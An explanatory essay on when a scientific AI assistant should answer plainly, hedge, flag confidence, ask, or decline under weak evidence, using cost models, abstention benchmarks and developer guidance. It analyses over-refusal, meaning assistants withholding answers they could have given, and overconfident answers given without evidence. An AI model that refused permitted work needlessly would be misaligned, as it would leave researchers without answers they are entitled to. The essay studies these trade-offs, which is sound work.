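# When a scientific AI assistant should decline to answer or say it is unsure

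## The ways an assistant can respond to weak evidence

A scientific assistant is an AI system that answers research questions, usually by searching papers or data and writing an answer from what it finds. Researchers use these assistants to summarise findings across many papers, check claims and look up details. A large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to produce more of it, writes the answer, and it can write a fluent paragraph whether or not the search found anything useful. The people who build and use these assistants therefore have to decide what the assistant should do when the evidence is weak. It can answer plainly, soften its wording, state its confidence, ask the researcher a question or decline to answer. They also need to know how to interpret a refusal, which may mean that nobody has done the study or only that the assistant did not have the right paper.

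### From question to answer

*OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source assistant that works from 45 million open-access papers. Nature has since accepted the work, according to *Now in Nature* (2026) from Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI), and the report writer in Asta, Ai2's current research tool, descends from it. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026) presents a newer system, a search layer that other AI programs call to find evidence from the life sciences. The two systems search in different ways, but both interpret the question, search, select passages and write, in that order, and evidence can go missing at every step.

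The first step is interpretation, in which a language model turns the researcher's question into seven keyword queries. Librarian relies on Europe PMC, a free literature search engine that takes keywords, not sentences. The model writes several queries because genes and diseases go by several names, and a search for "ALS" may miss a paper indexed under "amyotrophic lateral sclerosis". If the model picks the wrong names, the search won't return the right paper.

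Librarian then fetches up to 50 papers for each query, with a maximum of 350. Often it gets only a paper's abstract. Europe PMC holds 40.7 million PubMed abstracts but 11.9 million full-text articles, and both Librarian and OpenScholar use the abstract when they find no open full text. The literature search in *Medea*, an AI agent for finding new therapies, also returns abstracts. An abstract leaves out most of what a paper reports. LitQA2, a set of test questions about biology papers, contains only questions that a reader cannot answer from the abstract alone.

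An assistant keeps only part of the text it retrieves. OpenScholar may gather a thousand passages for one question. A second model scores each passage for relevance, citation counts also affect the score, and each paper can contribute at most three passages. Librarian keeps each paper's abstract and best-matching paragraphs, then picks out single sentences. It ignores figures and supplementary files, so it misses results that appear only there. The selected text, the question, any files from the researcher and any facts about the task make up the context, which is everything the model has available when it answers. Missing context is information that exists and would have made the question answerable, but never reached the context.

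After OpenScholar's model drafts an answer, it writes up to three comments on the draft, searches again if a comment points to a gap, and checks the citations at the end. A model can still fail to answer well when the search has succeeded. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) tested small models by giving them a question along with a passage that contained the answer. Among the failures of a seven-billion-parameter model, 61% had no meaningful overlap with the passage, and another 24% were hedging replies. Much larger models may well do better, but the result shows that a model can give an unsure reply even when it has the evidence it needs.

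A researcher who gets a poor answer usually can't tell which step produced it. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) separates three cases, each needing a different repair: the search missed the source, the search found the source but its key passage did not make it into the context, or the passage was in the context and the model failed to use it. *Graph Topology Meets Energy-Driven Pathfinding* (2026) classified 200 wrong answers to general-knowledge questions from one system, and in 149 of them the search had not retrieved any document with the needed evidence. The proportion may be different for scientific assistants. Retrieving more passages doesn't always help, since answer quality in the systems-level study peaked at a moderate number of passages and then fell.

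### Six responses to one question

In a hypothetical case, a researcher asks whether a drug called compound K improves memory in mice older than 18 months. The assistant has found three abstracts that all report better memory after treatment, but all three studies used young mice.

| Response | Invented reply about compound K |
|---|---|
| Plain answer | "Yes, compound K improves memory in mice older than 18 months." |
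| Hedged answer | "Compound K may improve memory in mice older than 18 months." |
| Flagged answer | "Compound K improves memory in mice older than 18 months. Confidence: low (50 to 65 of every 100 answers with this mark prove correct)." |
| Clarifying question | "I have found only studies of young mice. Do you have papers or data of your own on mice older than 18 months?" |
| Declining | "I can't answer this for mice older than 18 months. The three abstracts I found all tested young mice." |
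| Policy refusal | No rule applies to this question. If one did, the reply might be: "I can't answer questions about compound K, because the usage policy bars them." |

A plain answer states its conclusion without qualification, which is what a researcher wants when the evidence is good. Here it would extend a result from young animals to old ones. A flat "no" would be just as unfounded, because three abstracts that leave out old mice are no evidence that compound K fails in them. Systems do make this mistake. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) gives the example of a question about how much a company, Green Fields Co., raised through large-scale financing in December 2018. The retrieved passages covered 2018 but not fundraising. The system replied that the company had raised nothing, when it should have said it could not answer.

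The hedged answer makes the same claim as the plain one but weakens it with a word such as "may" or "suggests". The researcher can't tell from that word how likely the claim is, or that the problem is the age of the mice.

A flagged answer expresses doubt in a separate confidence label with a defined scale, not in the wording of the answer itself. Unlike with a hedge, anyone who keeps a record can later check whether answers marked "low" were right at the rate the scale defines for that label. The flag doesn't have to include a reason, though a line on why confidence is low would help.

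Unlike those two responses, a clarifying question doesn't yet commit the assistant to a claim. It asks the researcher for information the answer depends on. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which someone says that a dog has a prescription for 5 mg/kg of prednisone and asks how much to give her. The owner left out the dog's weight, and once they supply it, the assistant can calculate the dose. The compound K question is harder to resolve this way, because the researcher may have no data on old mice.

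Declining means withholding the answer because the evidence or information is insufficient, though the assistant may still explain what it found. Declining completes the assistant's response, whereas a clarifying question leaves it waiting for the researcher to reply.

In a policy refusal, the assistant withholds the answer because a safety or usage rule forbids it, regardless of the evidence. If a sound study of 20-month-old mice were added to the context, an assistant that had declined for lack of evidence should now answer, while a policy refusal would not change. Both are commonly called "refusals" and may begin with "I can't", so a researcher who isn't given a reason doesn't know whether to look for more evidence or give up on the assistant.

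Replies often mix these types. For example, "I can't say for old mice, but three studies report an improvement in young ones" declines the question and gives a plain answer to a narrower one. Each type has a drawback, ranging from making a wrong claim to withholding a useful answer.

### Counting answers and errors

It takes many questions to judge whether an assistant answers and declines when it should. Suppose a researcher asks an assistant 100 questions, and it answers 80 and declines 20. Its coverage, the share of questions it answers, is 80%. If 68 of the 80 answers are correct and 12 are wrong, its selective risk, the error rate among only the questions it answered, is 12 out of 80, or 15%.

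An assistant can also state its confidence in each answer. Suppose it marks 70 of the answers as 90% certain and ten as 50% certain. If 63 of the 70 and five of the ten are correct, the assistant is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches the share of answers at each confidence level that are correct. If only 49 of the 70 (70%) were correct, it would be overconfident in those answers.

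If the assistant had also declined the ten questions it flagged as doubtful, coverage would have dropped to 70% and selective risk to 10%, since seven of the remaining 70 answers were wrong. It would have avoided five errors but lost five correct answers. Neither coverage nor selective risk measures whether the assistant declined the right questions. If it could and should have answered eight of the 20 questions it originally declined, those eight are over-refusals, but neither figure reflects that.

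*EMBL AI Librarian* reports a test of this kind. The researchers gave 91 LitQA2 questions in open form to the language model GPT-5.4 and told it to use only the evidence that the search returned and to abstain when that was insufficient. They also ran the model with no search. Selective risk below is the percentage of the answers the model gave that were not correct.

| What GPT-5.4 could draw on | Coverage | Selective risk | Correct, out of all questions |
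|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 82.4% | 17.6% |
| Web search | 92.3% | 23.8% | 70.3% |
| Librarian | 95.6% | 17.4% | 78.9% |

Declining would have made the most sense when the model had no evidence, but the model answered every question and got more than four in five wrong.

An assistant can also have a low error rate in the answers it gives while leaving many questions unanswered. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (2024) reports results for PaperQA, an earlier scientific assistant, on the multiple-choice version of LitQA2. One option was "insufficient information", which the graders generally marked as "unsure". PaperQA was right in 76.5% of the answers it gave but in only 36.7% of all questions, so it answered roughly half of them. Its selective risk nearly matches that of GPT-5.4 with web search, which answered more than nine in ten questions,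 though the comparison is loose because the formats differ.

The share of all questions answered correctly can also hide the effect of giving an assistant access to the literature. On four sets of biology tasks, the older model GPT-4o answered 70.2% of questions without the literature tool Librarian and 64.8% with it. Its selective risk, the share of its answers that were wrong, fell from 51% to 46%, but the share of all questions it answered correctly barely changed, from 35.2% to 35.3%. The figures without Librarian come from the full benchmark, and those with it come from a public subset of about 80% of the benchmark.

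### What researchers mean by abstention

Declining to answer is called abstention, and researchers disagree about what it includes. *Characterizing LLM Abstention Behavior in Science QA with Context Perturbations* (Wen, Howe and Wang, 2024) uses a narrow definition. It removes or swaps the passages that come with science questions and counts a reply as an abstention only if it is "unanswerable". For PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions to which the correct answer is yes, no or maybe, it treats "maybe" as unanswerable. One such question is whether rugby headgear prevents concussion, and its passage reports that 62% of players tended to believe it could, while coaches were less convinced. "Maybe" seems a fair hedged answer to that question, but the paper treats it as a case for declining.

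Another narrow method looks for set phrases. *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques* (2024) counted a reply as an abstention if it used phrases such as "I cannot" or "I'm unable to". Some replies opened that way and then answered anyway, so the researchers also checked whether more than 100 words followed and included "however" or "but". Phrase matching can't distinguish declining from a policy refusal, because both use the same words.

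Kirichenko and colleagues used a much broader definition, counting any response that refrains from answering directly as an abstention, including caveats, expressions of uncertainty and answers to only part of the question. They excluded refusals on policy, safety or copyright grounds as a different subject. A small language model classified the responses, and it was right on 88% of a hand-labelled sample. The classification instructions in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) are about as broad and also count replies that make assumptions as abstentions.

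*Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), treats abstention as a spectrum that includes refusals over potential harm. It calls a reply that both answers and abstains "partial abstention", but it excludes replies that reframe the question. So the mixed reply about young mice, probably the one a researcher would find most useful, is an abstention by Kirichenko and colleagues' definition but a doubtful case by the survey's. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* also uses "refusal" broadly, to include hedging replies.

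The "unanswerable" rule would count at most one of the six replies about compound K as an abstention, the declining reply. The AbstentionBench definition could count four, from the hedged answer through to the declining reply, depending on how its sorting model classified a lone "may". The survey's spectrum could also include the policy refusal. An assistant that put "may" in every answer and never declined would have an abstention rate of zero under the "unanswerable" rule, but its rate could be close to 100% under the AbstentionBench definition.

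## When declining is better than a flagged answer

Coverage and selective risk describe how an assistant behaves over many questions. Whether it should answer a particular question depends on how much a wrong answer would harm the researcher and how much having no answer would. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) argues that in science it is often better to decline. The argument has three premises: a wrong conclusion does more harm than no conclusion, the assistant can tell its weaker answers from its stronger ones, and declining does little harm. If all three hold, an assistant that withholds its weakest answers serves researchers better than one that answers everything. But the premises hold better in some research than in others, and even where they hold, a flagged answer may be better than either a plain answer or a refusal.

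### The threshold for a plain answer

Suppose that a right answer is worth 1 to the researcher, a wrong one costs c, and declining is worth 0. If the answer has probability p of being right, its expected value is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × c = p(1 + c) − c

Answering is better than declining when p, the probability that the answer is right, is greater than c/(1 + c), where c is the harm of a wrong answer divided by the benefit of a right one. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, c is 4 and the threshold is 0.8. At that probability, ten answers would include, on average, eight right ones with a total benefit of 8 and two wrong ones with a total harm of 8, so the researcher would break even. This is a form of Chow's rule, from C. K. Chow's 1970 work on the "reject option", which lets a classifier leave an input unlabelled.

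| Cost of a wrong answer (c) | Answer when p is above | Invented example of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.20 | A lead that one quick test rules out |
| 1 | 0.50 | An afternoon spent on the wrong papers |
| 4 | 0.80 | A failed experiment |
| 19 | 0.95 | A wrong dose in a trial protocol |

A researcher can also use a confidence threshold to work out how bad it assumes a mistake would be. Someone who wants to be 95% sure before acting is treating a mistake as 19 times as bad as a right answer is good, which may be more than they intended.

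The earlier assistant answered 80 of 100 questions, 68 correctly and 12 incorrectly, and was only 50% sure of ten of those answers. With a penalty of c = 4 for each wrong answer, it scores 68 − 48 = 20. Declining the ten doubtful questions would have left 63 right and seven wrong, for a score of 63 − 28 = 35. With c = 0.5, answering all 80 scores higher, at 62 against 59.5. We therefore can't judge whether the assistant declined enough without first deciding how much to penalize a mistake.

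### Selective risk and coverage as formulas

Abdaljalil and colleagues define both measures with a selection function g, which equals 1 when the system answers question x and 0 when it declines. F(x) is the system's answer, y is the correct answer, and the loss ℓ is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. E stands for the average over all the questions the system might meet. Leaving the retrieved evidence out of the notation, the definitions are:

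Coverage: φ = E[g(x)]

Selective risk: R = E[ℓ(F(x), y) × g(x)] / E[g(x)]

Multiplying the loss by g removes declined questions from the error count, and dividing by coverage gives the error rate among answered questions. For the 100 questions, that is 12/100 divided by 80/100, or 15%, as before. Selective risk is undefined for a system that declines everything, because its coverage is zero. A system that answers only one easy question can have a selective risk of zero, so Abdaljalil and colleagues look for the lowest risk at a given coverage.

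Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong answer −c, and declining 0. If the assistant answers a share φ of questions and gets a share R of those wrong, the average value per question asked is φ × [1 − (1 + c)R]. This is negative when R, the selective risk, exceeds 1/(1 + c), which is 20% when c is 4. Above that threshold, the researcher would do better with an assistant that declined every question.

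With c = 4, GPT-5.4's net value per question on the LitQA2 biology questions was about −3.1 without search, −0.18 with web search and 0.12 with the Librarian search layer. The web-search version answered most questions correctly but would still have done net harm. With c = 1, it was clearly useful, at 0.48 per question.

### Whether the assistant can tell which answers are weak

An assistant can use the threshold only if it can estimate p. Abdaljalil and colleagues built a system that estimates its own confidence from the evidence. A language model first splits the claim or question into short conditions that must hold, and marks at least one as critical. A second model compares each condition with each sentence of evidence and scores how strongly the sentence supports or contradicts it. The system then calculates a margin for each condition by subtracting the highest contradiction score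 from the highest support score. If one study strongly supports a condition and another contradicts it just as strongly, the margin is zero. The system's confidence is the largest margin, in either direction, among the critical conditions, and it declines to answer when this confidence falls below a chosen threshold.

The researchers tested the approach with six language models on PubMedQA and on SciFact, a set of scientific claims to support or refute. They report that declining low-confidence cases cut the error rate substantially while a moderate share of cases was still answered, and that accuracy differed only modestly between models. This fairly supports the premise that a system can separate its more reliable answers from its less reliable ones, at least on these two benchmarks. But the evaluation counted all errors equally, while the system's design assumes that wrongly affirming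 a claim is worse than wrongly rejecting one.

This confidence score could be misleadingly high for the compound K question. Suppose the language model splits the question into two critical conditions: that compound K improves memory in mice, and that the effect holds in mice older than 18 months. The three abstracts support the first condition, with a score of 0.9 for support and 0.05 for contradiction. They have no bearing on the second, where both scores are 0.1. Confidence is the larger of the two gaps between support and contradiction, 0.85. The system answers "yes" to a question if the evidence supports at least one critical condition and contradicts none, so it would tell the researcher with high confidence that compound K works in old mice. Its rule for checking claims requires support for every critical condition and would return "not enough information".

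If the system used the smallest margin instead, its confidence would be zero and it would decline. The largest margin makes more sense for a "no", because one contradicted condition is enough to refute a claim, but it can greatly overstate confidence in a "yes".

The scores aren't probabilities either, because Abdaljalil and colleagues did not calibrate them. A developer who wanted to apply Chow's rule would first have to test the system on questions with known answers to find the score at which four in five answers are correct. Sorting answers from weak to strong is easier, and a system can do it well even when its stated confidence is far from its actual accuracy.

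### When wrong answers are cheap

Few people would dispute that a wrong answer does some harm, but this only puts the confidence threshold for answering above zero. If the harm, c, is small, the assistant should hardly ever decline. The argument for declining needs mistakes to do a lot of harm. That seems true of the example Abdaljalil and colleagues give, endorsing an ineffective treatment. They assume that false support does more harm than false refutation, and that declining does none.

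A high confidence threshold suits exploratory work poorly. Suppose a chemist asks for compounds that might protect ageing neurons and will check every suggestion with a test the lab already runs each week. A wrong suggestion wastes one small sample. If that makes c equal to 0.05, the threshold is just under 0.05, and the chemist should welcome suggestions that work one time in twenty. An assistant that answered only when it was 80% sure would withhold nearly every suggestion of interest.

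The chemist's case also contradicts the assumption about false support and false refutation, because a false "no" is the worse error for this researcher. If the assistant wrongly says that a compound looks promising, the weekly test exposes the mistake, but if it wrongly rules the compound out, the lab never tests it and probably nobody finds out.

Declining has a downside here because the chemist loses a lead. If declining causes a loss of d, the assistant should answer whenever p is greater than (c − d)/(1 + c). With c = 4 and d = 0.5, that lowers the threshold from 0.8 to 0.7. For the chemist, whose c is only 0.05, the assistant should always answer if d is 0.05 or more. Outside exploratory work, d might be the hour a researcher spends repeating the search by hand, or the harm done when they take the question to a less careful assistant that answers everything. It will usually be lower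 if the assistant reports what it found. For example, "The three abstracts I found all tested young mice" saves the researcher some of that hour, which a bare "I can't answer" would not.

Wrong answers can still do harm in exploratory work. A wrong lead can take up a year of a doctoral student's time, and a speculative suggestion can end up in a grant application as background. Whether the assistant should guess depends on what the researcher will do next. If the next step is a test that takes little time or money, a wrong guess does little harm and declining could withhold a useful lead, so the assistant should offer its guesses. If the next step is a long commitment, a mistake does just as much harm when the work is called exploratory.

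### Adding a flag

So far the assistant has had two choices. A flagged answer adds a third, and its value comes from giving the reader a reason to check. Suppose that checking costs k whether the answer turns out right or wrong, and that it catches every error. A right answer is then worth 1 − k. A wrong one costs only k, because the reader finds the mistake before acting on it. The expected value of a flagged answer is

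p(1 − k) + (1 − p)(−k) = p − k

Flagging is better than declining when p > k, and better than answering plainly when p − k > p − c(1 − p), which simplifies to p < 1 − k/c. With k = 0.2 and c = 4, the assistant should decline when p is below 0.2, flag when it is between 0.2 and 0.95, and answer plainly when it is above 0.95. Under the two-way rule, it would have declined whenever p was below 0.8, so the flag makes answers between 0.2 and 0.8 usable.

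That range narrows as checking becomes harder and k rises, until the two boundaries meet at k = c/(1 + c), which is 0.8 in this example. Above that value, flagging is never the best choice and Chow's rule applies again. A reader may be able to check a claim about a published result by reading one paragraph of a paper, but there may be no published result for compound K in old mice. If the researcher can check the answer only by running the experiment, and the experiment costs nearly as much as the answer is worth, a flagged answer is of little use to them.

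Checks also miss errors. If readers catch only nine errors in ten, the chance of being right at which flagging becomes better than declining rises from 0.2 to 0.43. Counting the loss to the researcher from a refusal lowers this threshold. If that loss is 0.2, the same as the loss from a perfect check, flagging is better than declining for any answer with some chance of being right.

### Readers who ignore the flag

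The sums above assume that every reader who sees a flag acts on it. Suppose instead that half of them ignore it and treat the answer as plain. With c = 4, the answer is worth 5p − 4 to those readers. To the half who check, it is still worth p − 0.2. The average is

½(5p − 4) + ½(p − 0.2) = 3p − 2.1

This is above zero only when p is greater than 0.7. An answer with an even chance of being right had an expected value of 0.3 when everyone checked it, but now has an expected value of −0.6, so the assistant should decline. The boundary between flagging and answering plainly stays at 0.95, because a flag makes no difference to readers who ignore it, and the losses for readers who check are the same as before.

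The result can change even when fewer than half of readers ignore the flag. If a share s ignores it, flagging beats declining when p is greater than [sc + (1 − s)k]/(1 + sc). The boundary rises from 0.2 to 0.41 if one reader in ten ignores the flag, and to about 0.58 if one in four does. Because an unchecked error is 20 times as bad as a check, a few careless readers can cancel the benefit to many careful ones.

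Other readers may discard any answer that carries a warning. For them a flagged answer is the same as a refusal, so they don't affect the choice between flagging and declining. They do make it worse to flag a good answer, because they will discard it. If half of readers discard flagged answers and the other half check them, the assistant should start answering without a flag when its confidence reaches about 0.87.

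To show how these differences add up, the table gives the total value of the 80 answers from the earlier example for c = 4 and k = 0.2. Seventy of the answers are at 90% confidence and ten are at 50%.

| What the assistant does | Value if every reader checks flags | Value if half ignore them |
|---|---|---|
| Answers all 80 plainly | 20 | 20 |
| Answers 70 plainly, declines ten | 35 | 35 |
| Answers 70 plainly, flags ten | 38 | 29 |
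| Flags all 80 | 52 | 36 |
| Flags 70, declines ten | 49 | 42 |

The assistant should flag all 80 answers if every reader checks them, but decline the ten doubtful ones if half the readers don't. Its evidence and confidence are the same in both cases, so a developer can't choose between flagging and declining by testing the assistant alone. The choice depends on how people respond to flags, which only studies of readers can establish. The example also leaves out a likely side effect of flagging everything, which is that readers may stop looking at the flags.

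### Who should set the threshold

Both c and k describe the researcher's situation. Only the researcher knows whether the answer will go into a brainstorming document or a treatment plan, and whether they already have the original paper open. An assistant that declines below 0.8 has decided for them that a mistake does four times as much harm as a right answer does good. One could object that the assistant should instead give its best answer with a calibrated probability and let the reader decide whether 40% is good enough. Someone with a threshold of 0.8 can treat that answer as a refusal, and someone with a threshold of 0.2 can use it, so a flagged answer seems to give both of them more than a refusal would.

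The objection is right about who should choose the threshold. A single threshold of 0.8 would withhold nearly every suggestion useful to the chemist and let through answers far too doubtful for a trial protocol. Setting the threshold doesn't have to be a technical task for the developer. In Abdaljalil and colleagues' system, someone can change it after the model has answered, without retraining the model, so the same system could serve both researchers.

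Declining can still be better than giving a flagged answer. Readers can apply their own threshold only if the stated confidence is calibrated and they take notice of it. If many of them ignore it, always answering does more harm than the objection implies, and some of that harm falls on people who never saw the flag, such as a patient or a colleague who copies the claim. An assistant that always answers also applies the same threshold to everyone, since it answers however low its confidence is.

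Many users never say how much harm a mistake would do, so an assistant needs a default. If declining has a value of 0, a needless refusal loses at most 1, the value of a right answer. A plain answer given when the assistant should have declined can lose far more. Suppose the assistant assumes a penalty of c = 4 for a wrong answer, but the researcher's real c is 19. If it answers plainly when its probability of being right is p = 0.85, the expected loss is 2. If the real c is 0.25 and the assistant declines at p = 0.5, the researcher misses out on only about 0.38. That favours a cautious default where the stakes are unknown and may be high, provided that the researcher can easily change it. The assistant could, for instance, decline and offer a low-confidence guess on request, so that anyone who asks for the guess has at least read the warning.

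### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Developers have to choose such a default for millions of users, and some publish their choice. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, ranks five outcomes from a confident right answer at the top to a confident wrong one at the bottom (OpenAI, 2025). "Hedged" there covers any answer with a warning about uncertainty, so the ranking can be compared with the values for a flagged answer (with c = 4 and k = 0.2).

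| Outcome, from best to worst | Value if every reader checks | Average value if half ignore the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Confident right answer | 1 | 1 |
| Hedged right answer | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 |
| Hedged wrong answer | −0.2 | −2.1 |
| Confident wrong answer | −4 | −4 |

The order in every column matches the ranking, but the ranking alone doesn't determine when to decline. The assistant should decline below 0.2 if every reader checks and below 0.7 if half don't, and both thresholds are consistent with the ranking. The assistant also has to respond before it knows which outcome will follow, so someone has to specify how much worse each outcome is than the one above it.

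OpenAI comes closer to a decision rule elsewhere in the same document. As a rule of thumb, the model should express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, change what the user does, taking into account how uncertain it is and how much harm a wrong answer could cause. This is close to the condition for flagging an answer rather than giving it plainly, which is that the expected harm from an error, c(1 − p), exceeds the burden of checking. The words "or should" cover users who ought to check but won't. For these users, OpenAI asks for more explicit warnings when the stakes are high, but such warnings help only if they get users to check.

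Some of its worked examples do favour declining. One concerns MD5 hashes, strings of 32 characters calculated from a piece of text. The hash of "hello" appears all over the web, so the model may give it from memory. For "gremlin", the model should say that it isn't sure and recommend a tool that computes hashes. A wrong guess counts as a violation even if the model introduces it with "I believe". The cost model also favours declining, because a guess has almost no chance of being right and checking it means running the tool that would have produced the answer.

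OpenAI's other examples show that "no answer" belongs in the middle of the ranking only when the model has made an effort or told the user how to get further. If a model tries several approaches to a hard mathematics problem, fails and says so, its response has only "minor issues". Replying that the question is too hard is a violation, and so is giving a confident wrong solution. Similarly, when a user sends a blurry photograph of a pill bottle, the model should ask for the name of the medicine. Replying only "I can't answer that" is a violation, as is guessing that the pill is ibuprofen.

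The document also recommends making a claim less precise when the exact figure is uncertain, such as saying that "over 100" large animal species died out in the last ice age rather than "127". A vaguer answer is less useful to the researcher but more likely to be right, so it can pass the threshold when the exact figure would not. The reply that compound K improved memory in young mice is similar because it limits the claim to what the studies tested.

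Under the 2025 guidance, a model should express doubt in conversational language and avoid percentages unless the user or developer asks for them. This default is probably the part of the guidance least suited to a scientific assistant, because a researcher who wants to apply a personal threshold needs a figure. Developers can override the default, and those who build tools for researchers have good reason to.

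The ranking reflects OpenAI's position in October 2025, and the company has since revised the document. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list an August update that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. A larger revision on 29 October 2026 reorganised the guidance around five underlying values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that it also dropped most of the detailed guidance on style. Transparency about what a model does and doesn't know remains a stated aim, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the old and new versions similar in practice.

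These documents set targets that models can miss. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) calls the Model Spec a "north star" and presents tests of how well models follow it. When OpenAI published the October 2026 revision, it said its current models did not yet fully reflect the new text, according to CNA.

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic's Claude models should behave, takes a different approach. It asks for a model that is exceptionally helpful while holding high standards of honesty. The same blogger, thezvi, lists "calibrated" among the qualities this honesty includes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. An assistant needs calibration to estimate p, but calibration does not determine c or k. A perfectly calibrated assistant that is 50% sure of an answer could flag it as 50% likely or decline to give it, and calibration would not help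 it decide which the researcher needed.

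## What it means for evidence to be too weak

The threshold for answering depends on p, the probability that the assistant's answer is right. Evidence strength is a separate measure of how well the available studies support a conclusion. For example, an assistant that has read the three abstracts on compound K can be almost certain that none of them tested old mice, so it can be very sure when it answers that the evidence on old mice is poor.

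Evidence can be strong even when the assistant has good reason to doubt its own reading of it. For example, a large, careful trial may have settled a question, but the assistant may be working from a garbled copy of the results table.

| Evidence | Invented reply when the assistant is sure of its reading | Invented reply when it is unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | "Two large trials found that the drug lowers blood pressure." | "A large trial tested this, but I may have misread its results table." |
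| Weak | "The only study had nine patients and no control group." | "I found one small study, and I can't tell whether it had a control group." |

If the assistant marked all of these replies except the first "low confidence", the researcher wouldn't know what to do next. The researcher should check the paper if the assistant may have misread a table, but needs a better study if the only evidence is a study of nine patients.

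### How medical reviewers report weak evidence

Medical reviewers have formal ways of saying that evidence is weak. Cochrane, an international non-profit, publishes systematic reviews, which gather and weigh the studies of a treatment. Cochrane reviewers use a framework called GRADE to rate the certainty of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low.

*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the results of a Cochrane review of cholera vaccines. Each finding has its own certainty rating, listed next to the number of trials and participants. Two doses of the vaccine Shanchol reduced cases by 37% at one year, and the reviewers rated this evidence as high-certainty. At two years the reduction was 64%, but they rated the evidence as moderate-certainty. A reader who judged reliability by the size of the effect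 would have wrongly trusted the two-year finding more.

Polzak and colleagues turned findings from 100 Cochrane reviews into questions about whether a treatment makes some outcome higher or lower. Three of the five possible answers report no clear effect, for different reasons:

- "No difference" is a result. Researchers compared the treatments and found that they did about equally well.
- "Uncertain effect" means that the reviewers analysed the data but could not reach a firm conclusion.
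- "Insufficient data" means that no study looked at this combination of treatment, comparison and outcome, or that none had enough data to analyse.

The question about compound K in old mice belongs under "insufficient data". Answering "no difference" would invent a finding.

The US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on screening and other preventive care, issues an "I statement" when the evidence is insufficient to weigh a service's benefits against its harms. Doctors shouldn't read this as advice against the service.

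Cochrane also publishes reviews that found no eligible studies. Polzak and colleagues excluded the ones they came across while assembling their questions, so every question in their test comes with at least one study to read.

The empty review would be the easiest of these three formats for an assistant to copy, because it takes good record-keeping and very little judgement. The assistant would state the question, where it searched, what would have counted as an eligible study and why it excluded what it found. For compound K, it could reply, "I looked for studies that measured memory in mice older than 18 months. I found three studies of compound K and excluded all three because the mice were young." But a systematic review takes 67 weeks on average, according to Polzak and colleagues, so an assistant that searches for a few minutes has much better grounds for saying it found no eligible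 studies than for saying none exist.

The I statement suits questions about whether to do something. An assistant could say that it can't weigh a drug's benefits against its harms, but still report what the studies found about each.

GRADE is much harder to copy, because the words "low certainty" are only another hedge unless they rest on an appraisal of the studies. If a Cochrane review already covers the question, the assistant can quote the reviewers' rating and name the review. Otherwise, it has to appraise the studies itself.

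### Splitting a claim into conditions

Abdaljalil and colleagues automated the simpler judgement of whether the text in the context supports each part of a claim. A language model usually splits a claim or question into two to four conditions and marks about 60 to 70% of them as critical. A smaller model then scores each condition against every sentence of evidence, a task called natural language inference. The system uses the scores to label each condition as supported, contradicted or missing evidence, then applies fixed rules to the labels to produce an answer.

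In the compound K example, the condition about mice in general had a margin of 0.85 between support and contradiction, so it is labelled "supported". The condition about old mice had a margin of 0 and would be labelled "missing evidence". Because confidence is the largest margin, the system would still answer "yes" at a threshold of 0.5.

Abdaljalil and colleagues chose the largest margin because they wanted one decisive piece of evidence to count, above all a clear contradiction. They also discuss using the smallest margin or the mean. Either would make the system decline here, but the mean, 0.425, would do so only because there are so few conditions. If the language model had split the question into three well-supported conditions and one with no evidence, the mean would be about 0.64 and the system would answer "yes". Their theoretical defence of the rules doesn't cover this case, because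 it assumes that a positive verdict needs support for every critical condition, which the rule for questions doesn't require.

Abdaljalil and colleagues acknowledge another problem that changing the formula would not fix. A margin of zero can mean either that no sentence bears on the condition or that strong sentences on both sides cancel out. A researcher would want to know which, because missing evidence calls for a first experiment, while conflicting evidence calls for examining why two experiments disagree.

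The score also treats evidence strength and confidence as the same thing. If nobody has studied a claim, every margin is close to zero, and so is the system's confidence, even though "not enough information" may be the verdict that warrants the most confidence.

### Checking the reported results

The summary of the paper states that declining "substantially reduces risk at moderate coverage levels". Its results tables give much less support for this than the wording suggests. They list each model's accuracy when the system answers everything, along with the error rate when it answers about 90% and 80% of the questions. Subtracting accuracy from 100% gives the error rate at full coverage, which the paper doesn't set beside the other two. These are the figures for PubMedQA:

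| Language model in the system | Error, all questions | Error at 90% coverage | Error at 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-large | 44.0% | 45.1% | 46.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 51.5% | 54.2% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek chat | 56.0% | 57.5% | 59.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.0% | 63.3% | 61.9% |
| Mistral Large | 62.5% | 65.1% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.2 chat | 65.0% | 67.5% | 65.6% |

For all six models, the error rate was higher after the system declined its least confident answers. With GPT-4o mini, 100 questions would produce about 52 errors. If the system declined 20 of them, about 45 errors would remain among the other 80, so about 13 of the 20 declined answers would have been correct.

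The increases are small. Every accuracy figure is a multiple of half a percentage point, which would fit a test of 200 questions. With so few questions, a change of two or three points could be chance. The six rows also aren't independent, because the same smaller model checked the evidence in each. The table shows no sign of the promised improvement, but these limits mean it doesn't prove that declining makes matters worse.

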